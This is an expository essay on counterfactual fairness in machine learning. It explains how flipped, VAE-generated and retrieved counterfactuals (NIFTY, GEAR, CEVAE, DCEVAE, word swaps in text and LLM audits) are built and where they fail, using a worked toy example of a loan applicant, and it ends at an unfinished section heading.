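# Flipped, generated and retrieved counterfactuals in fair machine learning

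## What a counterfactual is in fair learning

Machine-learning models score loan applicants, defendants and job candidates, and a model trained on past decisions can repeat the discrimination in them. Fair machine learning is the field that tries to measure and prevent this. One of its central ideas is the counterfactual, the version of a person that would have existed had a *sensitive attribute* been different. The sensitive attribute, written S below, is a characteristic such as race, sex or age that should not drive the decision.

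Suppose a bank rejects a woman's loan application, and she asks whether it would have lent to her had she been a man. The bank has her record and the records of many men, but no record of the man she would have been, and collecting more data would not produce one. Anyone who wants to answer her has to construct that record or find a substitute, and researchers disagree about how.

### Counterfactual fairness

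Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned her question into a requirement on the model: the prediction must be the same for a person and for that person's counterfactual. For someone with features X = x and sensitive attribute S = s, this means

$$P(\hat{Y}_{S\leftarrow s}(U)=y \mid X=x, S=s) = P(\hat{Y}_{S\leftarrow s'}(U)=y \mid X=x, S=s)$$

for every possible prediction y and every value s′ that S can take. Ŷ is the model's prediction, U stands for background factors that nobody has recorded, and the subscript S←s′ means "had S been set to s′". Both sides condition on the same evidence, namely the person's actual features and actual group. So the formula compares one woman with herself in another world. It does not compare women with men.

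Kusner and colleagues' definition holds constant only what S does not cause. If being a woman has lowered an applicant's salary, the record of the man she would have been has to show a higher salary. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) makes the same point about a loan applicant: gender affects job opportunities, so a counterpart of another gender would probably not have the same income. Paraphrases of the definition are often wrong on this point. For example, the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a fair loan process as one that yields the same decision for an applicant of another race or gender, "provided all other attributes remain constant".

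### Computing the other version of a person

Working out that other salary takes a structural causal model: a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and of unobserved background factors. Here is a very small one. People belong to group 0 or group 1, and their yearly income in thousands is

$$X = U + 10 \cdot S$$

where U follows a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. Membership of group 1 is worth an extra 10,000 a year. The town has two districts. District A holds 90% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, everyone else lives in district B, and within each group the district has nothing to do with U. Ana belongs to group 0, earns 45 and lives in district A.

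Kusner and colleagues take the procedure for computing a counterfactual from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three steps:

1. *Abduction.* Infer the background factors from the evidence. Ana's income is 45 = U + 0, so her U is 45.
2. *Action.* Replace whatever determined S with the new value, S = 1.
3. *Prediction.* Recompute everything downstream of S, keeping the same background factors. Ana's income becomes 45 + 10 = 55.

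Her true counterfactual income is therefore 55. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) applies the same steps to a scenario inspired by the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which a tax authority predicts fraud from income. Income, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals 0.5 + 0.2·N + U, with N = 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his U is 0.2, and as an immigrant he would have had an income of 0.7. The model predicts a 0.2 probability of fraud for Bob, and it passes the test for him if that probability stays similarly low at an income of 0.7.

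These equations let us recover U exactly, but we can't determine which district Ana would have lived in as a member of group 1. If the tenth of group 1 that lives in district A would also have lived there as members of group 0, Ana would have stayed in A with probability 1/9. If those people would instead have lived in B as members of group 0, Ana would certainly have moved. Census results would be the same in both cases, so no survey of the town can tell us which is true.

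That problem is general. Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are usually unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observable distribution. A counterfactual is therefore always relative to a stated model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) states that one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one.

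Ten variables allow about 4.2·10¹⁸ causal graphs (diagrams of which variable causes which), but a little knowledge of the causal order can greatly reduce how much counterfactuals vary between graphs. In a simulation with S and two other features, Valério and colleagues used an algorithm to infer causal graphs from 100 resamples of the data. Across these graphs, the counterfactual values of one feature had a variance of 0.146, which fell to 0.003 when the researchers required S to come before both features in the causal order.

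Another, more basic objection is that race and sex cannot be causes because nobody can intervene on them. Kusner and colleagues reply that "setting" someone's race is shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be feasible even if making them all together is not. For instance, experimenters who randomize the names on job applications intervene on the race that an employer perceives.

### Proxies, representations and graphs

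Deleting S from the data is not enough, because the remaining features may include *proxies*, which carry information about the sensitive attribute. In Ana's town, anyone who guesses a person's group from the district alone will be right nine times in ten.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the problem with car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also drive more red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer who sets prices by color alone overcharges people of that race, even though the formula doesn't include race. If the insurer fits a linear model to both color and race, the model can subtract race's contribution to the choice of color. What remains tracks aggressiveness, so including race makes the price fair.

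A safer approach is to compute predictions only from variables that S does not affect, which makes them counterfactually fair by definition. Such variables are scarce. In a dataset of 21,790 US law students, Kusner and colleagues judged that race and sex had biased every available score. They postulated a hidden variable, the student's "knowledge", estimated it from the scores, and predicted first-year grades from that estimate. This model was less accurate, with a prediction error (root mean squared error) of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every variable and 0.894 for one that omitted only race and sex. Its fairness also depends on the postulated causal model.

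A trained neural network turns each record into a vector of numbers, called its *representation*, and computes the prediction from that vector. Deleting S from the input does not remove it from the representation if other inputs act as proxies that encode it. Many researchers therefore want both the prediction and the representation to stay the same when S changes.

Much of the debate about counterfactuals concerns *graph neural networks*, which process data about people (nodes) and the links between them, such as friendships or similar payment histories. In each layer, the network combines a person's current vector with an aggregate of their neighbors' vectors, such as the average. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* why this can worsen bias. People tend to be linked to others in their own group, so repeated averaging makes the vectors within a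 group more alike and moves the groups' vectors further apart.

Suppose the two groups in Ana's town are equally large and everyone has links to the others in their district. The best guess of someone's group from their income alone is right 69% of the time. But the average income is 51 in district A and 59 in district B, so a network that averages over neighbors can infer someone's district from incomes alone, and from the district it can guess their group correctly 90% of the time.

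Links between people also complicate the counterfactual. In *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out that a bank's decision may depend on the race of an applicant's contacts, and that race can influence who those contacts are. To cover both effects, they require a person's representation to have the same distribution under every assignment of S to everyone in the graph, with features and links recomputed for each assignment.

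### Plausible and correct

A proposed counterfactual is *plausible* if it is likely under the observed data, meaning that such a person could well exist. It is *correct* if it equals what the causal process would have produced for this particular person. Neither property implies the other.

A member of group 1 who earns 60 and lives in district B is a plausible but wrong counterfactual for Ana. No record is more typical of group 1, but Ana would have earned 55 in that group. Eva belongs to group 0 and earns 85. Her correct counterfactual income is 95, which only about one in 4,300 members of group 1 reaches, so a filter for realistic records might well discard it.

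Some methods guarantee plausibility by construction. *FlipTest* (2019), a procedure for finding discrimination in classifiers, uses *optimal transport*, which maps one group's distribution onto the other's at the lowest total cost. The outputs therefore fall within the other group's distribution. With squared distance as the cost, the map adds 10 to Ana's income, which is the correct answer under the current income equation. If members of group 1 earned 110 − U instead, their incomes would have the same mean and spread, so optimal transport would still return 55 for Ana, but the correct answer would be 65.

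The most natural comparison, with someone from the other group who has the same income, also gives an incorrect counterfactual. A member of group 1 who earns 45 has a U of 35, while Ana's is 45. Kusner and colleagues use an equation of this form to show that two people with identical features are generally not each other's counterfactuals. If a lender's score is proportional to U, it is counterfactually fair, because changing S doesn't change U. But Ana would get a higher score than the group 1 member with the same income, and an auditor who compared the two would report discrimination.

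### Three measures of unfairness

Two common measures compare groups. ΔSP (for statistical parity) is the gap in the rate of positive predictions, and ΔEO (for equal opportunity) is the same gap among people whose true label Y is positive:

$$\Delta_{SP} = |p_0 - p_1|, \quad \text{where } p_s = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s)$$

$$\Delta_{EO} = |q_0 - q_1|, \quad \text{where } q_s = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s, Y=1)$$

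The third measure, δCF, is how much predictions change between people and their counterfactuals, and as with the other two, a lower value is fairer. Ma and colleagues define it as a difference between prediction probabilities under two assignments of S, and they estimate it as the share of people whose predicted label changes. A graph of n people has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so they sample a few, with 0%, 50% or 100% of people in group 1.

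They can disagree completely. Suppose that applicants in Ana's town repay a loan exactly when U is at least 50, and consider three lending rules:

| Who gets a loan | ΔSP | ΔEO | δCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone earning at least 50 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Group 0 earning at least 50; group 1 earning less than 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Group 0 earning at least 50; group 1 earning at least 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

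The single income threshold doesn't use S, and everyone who would repay gets a loan, but Ana is refused at 45 and would have been accepted at 55. The rule with a ceiling for group 1 accepts half of each group, so ΔSP is zero even though *every* applicant would have received the opposite answer in the other group. Kusner and colleagues warn that a constraint on averages permits strong discrimination against half the population if the other half is strongly favored. The rule with separate floors uses S explicitly and is counterfactually fair.

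Ma and colleagues' simulated data contain a less contrived case. FairGNN, which trains representations to hide S from a second network, had a ΔSP of 0.042, against 0.053 for GraphSAGE, a standard graph network with no fairness constraint. The methods look alike by this group measure, since the difference is well within the noise. But FairGNN did about four times worse on the counterfactual measure, with a δCF of 0.678 against 0.172 for GraphSAGE.

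The reliability of a δCF value depends on the counterfactuals used to compute it. In simulated data, researchers can compute the true counterfactuals from the equations that generated the data. For real data, Ma and colleagues fitted a simple causal model and used its output. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) had earlier used an "unfairness score", the percentage of people whose predicted label changes when only S is changed in their record. Guo and colleagues caution in their survey that a record with a new value of S may not be the true counterfactual.

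### Flipping, generating and retrieving

Researchers obtain counterfactuals in three main ways. A *flipped* counterfactual is a copy of a record with only S changed, as in NIFTY (Agarwal et al.). A *generated* counterfactual comes from a model such as a variational autoencoder, which compresses a record into latent variables and learns to rebuild the record from them. GEAR (Ma et al.) rebuilds the record with a different S. A *retrieved* counterfactual, or match, is a real person in the data with the other value of S who is otherwise similar.

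In *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that flipping and generation easily result in "non-realistic counterfactuals". Flipping changes S but not the features that S causes, so Ana's copy in group 1 still earns 45. Generation changes the other features too, but the model has no real counterfactuals to learn from, so training can't correct a wrong one. Guo, Li and colleagues propose retrieving counterfactuals from the data instead. For example, if a college rejected a female applicant, they would look for a male applicant with a similar background. Their method, CAF, does this for graphs.

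Calling a counterfactual "non-realistic" questions its plausibility, but the reasons behind the criticism are mostly about correctness, and using a real person doesn't automatically make a counterfactual more correct. The male applicant is plausible because he exists, but real data cannot show whether he is who *she* would have been. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets contain no true counterfactuals, so they built a simulated graph of 2,000 people to obtain some.

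## Flipping the sensitive attribute

Flipping is the easiest way to get a counterfactual because it needs neither a causal model nor a generative one. Researchers test a model by comparing its predictions for the original and flipped records, and they train it by penalizing any difference between those predictions.

### How NIFTY works

NIFTY, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, can be added to any graph neural network. It starts from a definition of fairness:

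$$\text{ENC}(u) = \text{ENC}(\tilde{u}^s)$$

ENC is the encoder, the part of the network that computes a representation for a person u. The symbol ũˢ stands for the same person with S flipped and everything else held constant. Agarwal and colleagues call the flip condition counterfactual fairness, but Kusner and colleagues' definition also requires recomputing whatever S causes. Ma and colleagues point out that the flip condition implicitly assumes that S has no effect on other features or on links. If that were true, the flipped record would be the correct counterfactual. In their survey, Guo and colleagues judge this assumption to be false in most situations.

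Training repeats four steps:

1. *Alter.* NIFTY makes a copy of each person with S flipped, and another with random noise. In the noisy copy, each feature other than S has a 10% chance of changing slightly, and each link has a 0.1% chance of disappearing.
2. *Encode.* The same encoder, with the same weights, processes the original and the copies. Engineers call this a twin or Siamese network.
3. *Compare.* A loss measures how far each copy's representation z̃ is from the original's representation z:

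$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(D(t(z_u), \text{sg}(\tilde{z}_u)) + D(t(\tilde{z}_u), \text{sg}(z_u))\right)\right]$$

Here t is a small extra layer, and D is the cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction. The stop-gradient sg keeps the vector it is applied to as a fixed target, so training adjusts only the other one.

4. *Balance.* An encoder that gave everyone the same vector would satisfy the definition and be useless. NIFTY therefore minimizes (1 − λ)·L_c + λ·L_s, where L_c is the ordinary classification loss and λ is 0.6.

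NIFTY also changes the network itself. Each layer multiplies a person's own vector by a weight matrix W_a. NIFTY divides this matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The resulting matrix can't enlarge the difference between two versions of a person.

Agarwal and colleagues' fairness theorem follows from this step. For a network with K layers,

$$\lVert \text{ENC}(\tilde{u}^s) - \text{ENC}(u) \rVert \le \prod_{k=1}^{K} \lVert W_a^k \rVert$$

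S is either 0 or 1, so flipping it moves the input by a distance of 1. If every matrix has norm 1, the representation moves by at most 1. But the definition requires that it not move at all, and a classifier that is sensitive enough to small changes can still give the two versions different labels. The same bound applies to a one-unit change in any other feature, so it isn't specific to S. The proof also drops the term for a person's neighbors, so it doesn't cover what happens when the neighbors' attributes flip too.

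Most importantly, the theorem limits how much the representation changes under a flip, but not how much it differs between a person and their true counterfactual.

### What a flip computes

Suppose a lender in Ana's town scores applicants by

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \cdot X + v \cdot S$$

where X is income and v is the weight on group membership. If we flip Ana, her income stays at 45 and her score changes by v. In her true counterfactual her income also rises by 10, so her score changes by v + 5. The flip omits everything that reaches the score through income, and it is off by 5 points whatever v is.

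A lender who sets v = 0 passes the flip test, but Ana would still have scored 5 points more as a member of group 1, because the model uses her income, which depends on her group. With v = −5, the score equals 0.5·U and is counterfactually fair, but flipping the attribute changes it by 5 points. With v = −2, the flip test gets the direction wrong. Flipping Ana's attribute to group 1 lowers her score by 2 points, although she would have scored 3 points more as a member of that group.

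The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. For the three lending rules of the previous section, these are the shares of people whose decision changes:

| Who gets a loan | Under a flip | In the true counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone earning at least 50 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Group 0 earning at least 50; group 1 earning less than 60 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Group 0 earning at least 50; group 1 earning at least 60 | 0.34 | 0 |

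The flip test gives a perfect mark to the single income threshold and fails the only counterfactually fair rule.

Any model that doesn't take S as an input will pass, because there is nothing to flip. Agarwal and colleagues seem to have noticed this problem, since they give "N/A" instead of zero as the unfairness score for one such competing method. But they also treat any representation that satisfies their definition as independent of S, when it can satisfy the definition and still reveal S. In Ana's town, an encoder that outputs only income satisfies the definition exactly, and anyone who sees its output can guess a person's group correctly 69% of the time.

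So an unfairness score near zero means that the network makes little use of the S column. Deleting the column would have achieved the same score.

### Flipped records as training data

Flips can be implausible as well as incorrect. Ana's income is half a standard deviation below the mean of group 0. Flipped Ana has the same income, but it is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean of group 1 and 2.7 times rarer there. She also still lives in district A, which is 9 times less common in group 1. Because income and district are independent within each group, we can multiply these ratios to find that her record is about 24 times rarer in group 1 than in group 0.

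Eva's flip goes the other way, since her income of 85 is about 20 times more typical of group 1 than of her own group. But if we flip everyone in the town, 90% of the records now labeled group 1 come from district A, the reverse of the actual pattern.

One reason training on such records might harm a model is that they lie where there is little real data. Training with this loss pushes the model toward a particular behavior for low earners of group 1 in district A, and if that behavior is wrong, there are few real records of such people to correct it.

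The other reason is that flips penalize real correlations. Suppose the bank wants to predict 0.5·U, which measures how much someone can repay. A linear model fitted to everyone's income and group would find the exact formula, 0.5·X − 5·S. Now suppose the groups are equally large and the bank adds a flipped copy of each record with the original label. Every person then appears once in each group, so S is unrelated to both income and the label, and the best linear fit becomes 0.4·X + 3. This model passes the flip test, but its typical error is 2.2 points, while the old model had none. It is also less fair, because Ana's score would rise by 4 points in her true counterfactual, while under the old model it would have stayed the same.

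This arithmetic proves that flips *can* damage a model, but it is less clear whether they do in practice. Guo, Li and colleagues write that non-realistic counterfactuals "may disrupt the underlying latent semantic structure" of the data and so hurt performance, but they don't test this. Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the same claim in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*. In their comparison on a social network, NIFTY was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than an unmodified network. However, they list exactly the same figures under "edge-dropping" elsewhere in the paper, so we can't tell whether the flips or the deleted links caused the drop.

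Agarwal and colleagues came closest to testing this when they switched off parts of NIFTY on data about criminal defendants. The twin loss alone lowered the AUROC (a measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance) from 86.5 to 84.8, which is within the noise. Weight normalization alone lowered it to 80.0. The twin loss uses noisy copies as well as flips, so this experiment doesn't isolate flips either, but it suggests that they weren't the main cause of the lower AUROC on this data.

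### Swapped words

In text, a flip replaces the words that refer to a group. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier that detects toxic comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability.

They trained classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tried three remedies, using a list of 35 identity words:

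- *Blindness* replaces every listed word with the same placeholder.
- *Augmentation* adds swapped copies of comments to the training data, with the original labels.
- *Logit pairing* penalizes differences between the raw scores of a comment and its swapped copy, much as NIFTY's twin loss does for representations.

On short non-toxic comments, the average gap between a comment and its swapped versions was 0.140 without any remedy. Augmentation reduced it only to 0.127, the strongest version of logit pairing reduced it to 0.002, and blindness made it zero by design. But the blind model gave both of the sentences above a 61% probability of being toxic, up from 2% for the harmless remark about straight people. Garg and colleagues warn that a blind model may still discriminate through proxies for the missing word. The remedies generalized poorly to identity words outside the list, where the gap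 was 0.091 without a remedy, 0.090 with blindness and 0.076 with the strongest pairing.

Some pairs shouldn't get the same prediction. "That's so gay" is a common insult online, but "That's so straight" isn't. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and argue that fairness requirements should exclude them. When they compared the strongest pairing model with the original, they found 83 toxic comments that only the original classified correctly. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals, compared with none of the 20 comments that only the pairing model got right. Sometimes the identity word is what makes a comment toxic, and the pairing model, penalized for using even real correlations, has learned to ignore it. Overall ranking accuracy hardly changed, so a single accuracy figure would not have shown the loss.

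Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments didn't solve the problem. The model still learned nearly identical vectors for different identity words, so it also treated toxic comments about different groups alike.

Swapping words in a text can also produce an equivalent of flipped Ana. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Swapping only the first word of the first sentence produces "Jews go to church".

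### Swaps in language models

Flips are now a common way to audit large language models, because anyone can edit a prompt. The edits have become more careful. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), for example, studies models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care. It uses 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions that differ in gender and first name but have the same symptoms, vital signs and medical history. It also changes gender and name separately. In one variant, a patient named Keisha becomes male but keeps the name. In another, her name becomes Aaliyah, which signals the same race, and her gender stays the same.

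*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) changes pronouns, grammatical agreement and gendered job titles in candidate profiles. English requires fewer of these edits than languages with grammatical gender, and the researchers expect rankings to change less in English for that reason alone.

When flipping a sensitive attribute in a text changes a model's output, the change may come from the edit in wording rather than from the attribute. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They conclude that every textual edit to an attribute also brings incidental changes in wording, so an auditor has to compare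 its effect with that of a harmless edit of similar length.

Yang and colleagues then revisited an earlier study of medical advice with this control. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none involved gender. The control can still detect an effect of gender, since swapping gender changed the answer far more often than paraphrasing did when the question was whether the patient was male. They add that paraphrases may alter the meaning slightly, which would make real effects harder to detect. A null result therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores gender.

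Counting changed answers can also miss bias. Yang and colleagues had the model Qwen3-32B decide whether the subjects of 4,472 biographies were professors or nurses. Rewriting a biography to be about a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This shift was systematic but small compared with the model's usual confidence, so it rarely changed the answer. δCF can miss such shifts too when it is computed as a share of changed labels.

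Individual swaps reveal effects that are lost in group averages. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that changing only the name on a résumé shifted language models' scores, mostly at the extremes, even where the gaps between groups vanished. Attributing such shifts to race or gender requires a comparison like *EQUITRIAGE*'s swap from Keisha to Aaliyah, which changes the name but not the race or gender it suggests.

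An auditor could also report a clear preference or none, depending on how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which a Mistral model had to infer whether Philippe or Elena was the manager. When the context favored Elena and randomness was low, the model picked her in 50% of 50 runs and Philippe in 26%. With more randomness, it picked Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%.

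Researchers also train language models on swaps. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. To handle asymmetric cases, they label a pair *invariant* if both prompts should get the same response, *dependent* if the response requires the demographic information, and *agnostic* if either is acceptable. They apply the fairness training only to invariant pairs, and they concede that the labels depend on contestable value judgments.

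The starting model treated the groups almost equally but wasn't very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful and widened the gaps between groups. Part of the cause was the reward model, which grades responses during training. It gave identical responses higher grades when the prompt described a white or male person.

Demir and colleagues' most direct remedy resembles NIFTY's twin loss. It penalizes differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. The resulting model did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests, but in free text it inserted short demographic phrases, and its two responses began alike and then diverged. Swapping the demographic words in one response and grading both responses under the same prompt worked better. All the remedies slowed the growth of bias without stopping it.

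### Direct discrimination, and whether race can be varied alone

Flipping S shows whether the model treats two people with otherwise identical records differently *because of S itself*, though it is a poor estimate of who someone would have been with a different S. In the lender's formula, the difference in treatment is v, and the flip test finds it exactly without a causal model of the town.

Lawyers call this direct discrimination or disparate treatment, and there is a good legal argument for using the flip to test for it. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) discusses a passage from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, an American employment case that Pearl cites in support of his causal theory. The court describes a flip when it says the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

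By this standard, the lender with v = −5 discriminates, because people with the same income get different scores. The lender with v = 0 doesn't discriminate directly, but fails Kusner and colleagues' test. No value of v satisfies both standards as long as the score uses income in this way. The choice between the standards depends on whether a lender should correct for the effect of group membership on income, which can't be determined by measuring the model.

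Some methods allow a choice between the two. A second essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes "path-specific" methods, which change race in a causal diagram, follow its effects along each path to the outcome, and keep only the effects along paths someone has judged fair. If every path through another feature counts as fair, only the direct effect of race remains objectionable, and flipping race alone measures that effect.

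The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects the whole approach in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, arguing that race can't be changed while everything else about a person stays the same. If race is a social category made up of practices and meanings, then a person's neighborhood, schooling and treatment by others are part of what it is to belong to it. Holding these constant while changing "race" reduces race to a sign such as skin color. On this view, discrimination is a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes an action and evaluates it. Identifying it requires an account of what the category means in a society and a moral theory of fair treatment, neither of which a causal effect can supply.

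One reply, proposed by James Greiner and Donald Rubin in 2011, is to study the effect of *perceived* race, which experimenters can vary by changing the names of fictitious applicants. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe this approach as the predominant view in causal inference and note that its adherents commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. If the two are equated, such studies can establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court. But a name may suggest a person's class, age or religion along with their race, and Yang and colleagues' paraphrases show that even the wording can have an effect.

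*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) treats race as a high-level summary of lower-level features, so that race can be a cause even though it is socially constructed. Researchers then have to state which features make up race in their model, and others can dispute the list.

Nobody doubts that the *input* to a model that reads a table or a prompt can be varied alone. Garg and colleagues say that they change words in a text and don't claim to change anyone's identity. Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies to the inference from "the output didn't change" to "the model doesn't discriminate". The lender with v = 0 could add a penalty for living in district A, where most of group 0 lives, and flipping the attribute would still not change the output.

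## Generating counterfactuals with variational autoencoders

Flipping only Ana's group membership S leaves her earning 45 and living in district A. Changing her other features too requires knowing how S affects them, and banks rarely have equations that describe this. Researchers who generate counterfactuals try to learn a substitute from data. They train one neural network to compress each record into latent variables, which should hold whatever S does not affect. They train a second network to rebuild the record from those latent variables and a value of S. Giving the second network the other value of S produces the counterfactual.

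### The training objective

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder takes a record x with its sensitive attribute s and returns a distribution q(h | x, s) over the latents h. The decoder takes a draw from that distribution, together with s, and returns a distribution p(x | h, s) over records. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(h \mid x,s)}\left[\log p(x \mid h, s)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(h \mid x, s)\,\Vert\, p(h)\right)$$

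The expectation measures reconstruction. It is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the record the encoder received. For a numeric feature such as income, it usually reduces to a squared error.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the encoder's output with a fixed prior p(h), usually a standard normal distribution. For one latent with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

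$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

so the encoder pays for placing someone far from zero and for being very precise about where. Without this penalty it could assign everyone an arbitrary code, and the decoder might produce nonsense for any code it had not seen in training. The whole objective never exceeds log p(x | s), the log-probability that the model gives the record, so researchers call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

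Generating a counterfactual follows Pearl's three steps, with encoding Ana replacing abduction, changing s from 0 to 1 as the action, and decoding as the prediction. If the latent equals her U up to scale, the decoder adds 10 and returns the correct counterfactual income of 55.

But every quantity in the objective comes from a record that exists, so training never checks the decoder's output for Ana in group 1.

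### How GEAR works

Ma and colleagues' method, GEAR, generates counterfactuals for graphs. It assumes that S influences people's features, links and labels but has no causes itself. If S has no causes, the background factors should be statistically independent of it, so Ma and colleagues train the latents to be independent of S.

Modeling a whole large graph takes too much computation, so GEAR extracts a small subgraph around each person. It ranks everyone else by personalized PageRank, which measures how often a walker would visit them by following random links and regularly jumping back to the central person. The subgraph contains the central person and the 19 highest-ranked others.

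A graph VAE then encodes everyone in the subgraph and rebuilds their features X and links A from their latents H and their sensitive attributes S:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \mathbb{E}_{q(H \mid X, A)}\left[-\log p(X, A \mid H, S)\right] + \text{KL}\left(q(H \mid X, A)\,\Vert\, p(H)\right)$$

This is the objective above with its sign reversed, because GEAR minimizes it. (X includes S here, so the encoder sees it.)

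To remove S from the latents, GEAR trains an adversary, a second network that tries to guess from H the average value of S in the subgraph, sorted into four ranges. The VAE minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \mathcal{L}_r + \beta \mathcal{L}_d$$

where L_d is higher the better the adversary guesses, and β is 10. The two networks take turns: the adversary improves its guesses, then the VAE changes the latents to defeat it. One person in 20 moves the average by only 0.05, so the adversary puts little pressure on any single latent. Still, the same encoder processes everyone, and if it consistently revealed people's S, the adversary could work out the average.

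Once the VAE is trained, GEAR makes two kinds of counterfactual for each person, using the subgraph centered on them. In *self-perturbation*, it changes the central person's S and decodes. In *neighbor-perturbation*, it keeps that person's S and twice assigns random values of S to everyone else in the subgraph. In both cases the decoder regenerates the features and links of the whole subgraph, so Ana could end up with a different income and different friends.

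The classifier's own encoder computes a representation z of the central person from the original subgraph, z̄ from the self-perturbed one and z̲ from the neighbor-perturbed ones. As in NIFTY, a loss pulls them together:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[(1-\lambda_s)\, d(z_i, \bar{z}_i) + \lambda_s\, d(z_i, \underline{z}_i)\right]$$

Here d is a distance such as the cosine distance, and λ_s, set to 0.4, is the weight on neighbors. GEAR adds 0.6 times this loss to the ordinary prediction loss, which uses only original records and their real labels. So GEAR doesn't need labels for the records it generates, even though its causal model lets S affect labels. This avoids the mistake of the bank that gave flipped Ana the original Ana's label.

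It is unclear how much the generator contributes. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with plain flips, δCF on their simulated data rose only from 0.002 to 0.006.

### Autoencoders for tabular data

The VAEs that fairness researchers use for tabular data derive from a method for estimating the effects of medical treatments. Louizos, Shalit and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models*, consider a patient whose socio-economic status affects both the medication they can get and their health. Nobody has recorded that status, but last year's income and place of residence are noisy indicators of it. Their causal effect VAE (CEVAE) infers this hidden cause as a latent variable and predicts the patient's health with and without the medication.

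Louizos and colleagues prove that CEVAE finds the right effect if it recovers the joint distribution of the hidden cause, the hints, the treatment and the outcome. They admit that there is little theory on when a VAE recovers this distribution, and they rely on VAEs' strong performance elsewhere.

CEVAE becomes a fairness method if the sensitive attribute S replaces the treatment. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, object that the latent has to help reconstruct S and therefore contains information about it. That information stays the same when S is later changed.

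A later variant, mCEVAE, forces the latents of both groups to have the same distribution. Kim and colleagues argue that this removes too much, because some features are correlated with S without being effects of it. For example, a woman who attended a women's college would have gone to a different school as a man, but she would have been born in the same year. If the women in a dataset happen to be older than the men, a latent that is independent of gender can't fully encode the year of birth. The decoder fills in the rest from gender, which makes her male counterfactual too young.

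GEAR's adversary could cause the same error. GEAR assumes that S has no causes, but S can still be correlated with features it doesn't affect because of how people enter the dataset. For example, a bank's female applicants may be older than its male applicants even if gender has no effect on age.

Kim and colleagues' own method, DCEVAE, uses two sets of latents: u_d for the features that S causes, and u_r for the rest. It adds to the VAE loss an estimate of

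$$\text{KL}\left(q(s, u_r, u_d)\,\Vert\, q(s, u_r)\,q(u_d)\right)$$

which is zero when u_d is independent of both S and u_r. Only u_d has to be free of S, so u_r can keep correlations like the one with the year of birth. To make a counterfactual, DCEVAE regenerates the features that S causes and leaves the others as they were.

Users don't need a full causal graph, but they have to specify which features S affects. For census data with gender as S, Kim and colleagues treat race, age and native country as unaffected and all other features as affected.

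They then compared estimates of how much being a man rather than a woman raises the probability of a high income. The reference value for the real data was 0.194. DCEVAE estimated 0.183, mCEVAE 0.148 and CEVAE only 0.095. This supports their diagnosis of CEVAE, but it is weak evidence that DCEVAE generates correct counterfactuals for individuals. If gender has no causes, the average effect equals the observed gap between men and women, and a model can reproduce that gap while assigning every individual the wrong counterfactual.

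### An income of 49, 55 or 65

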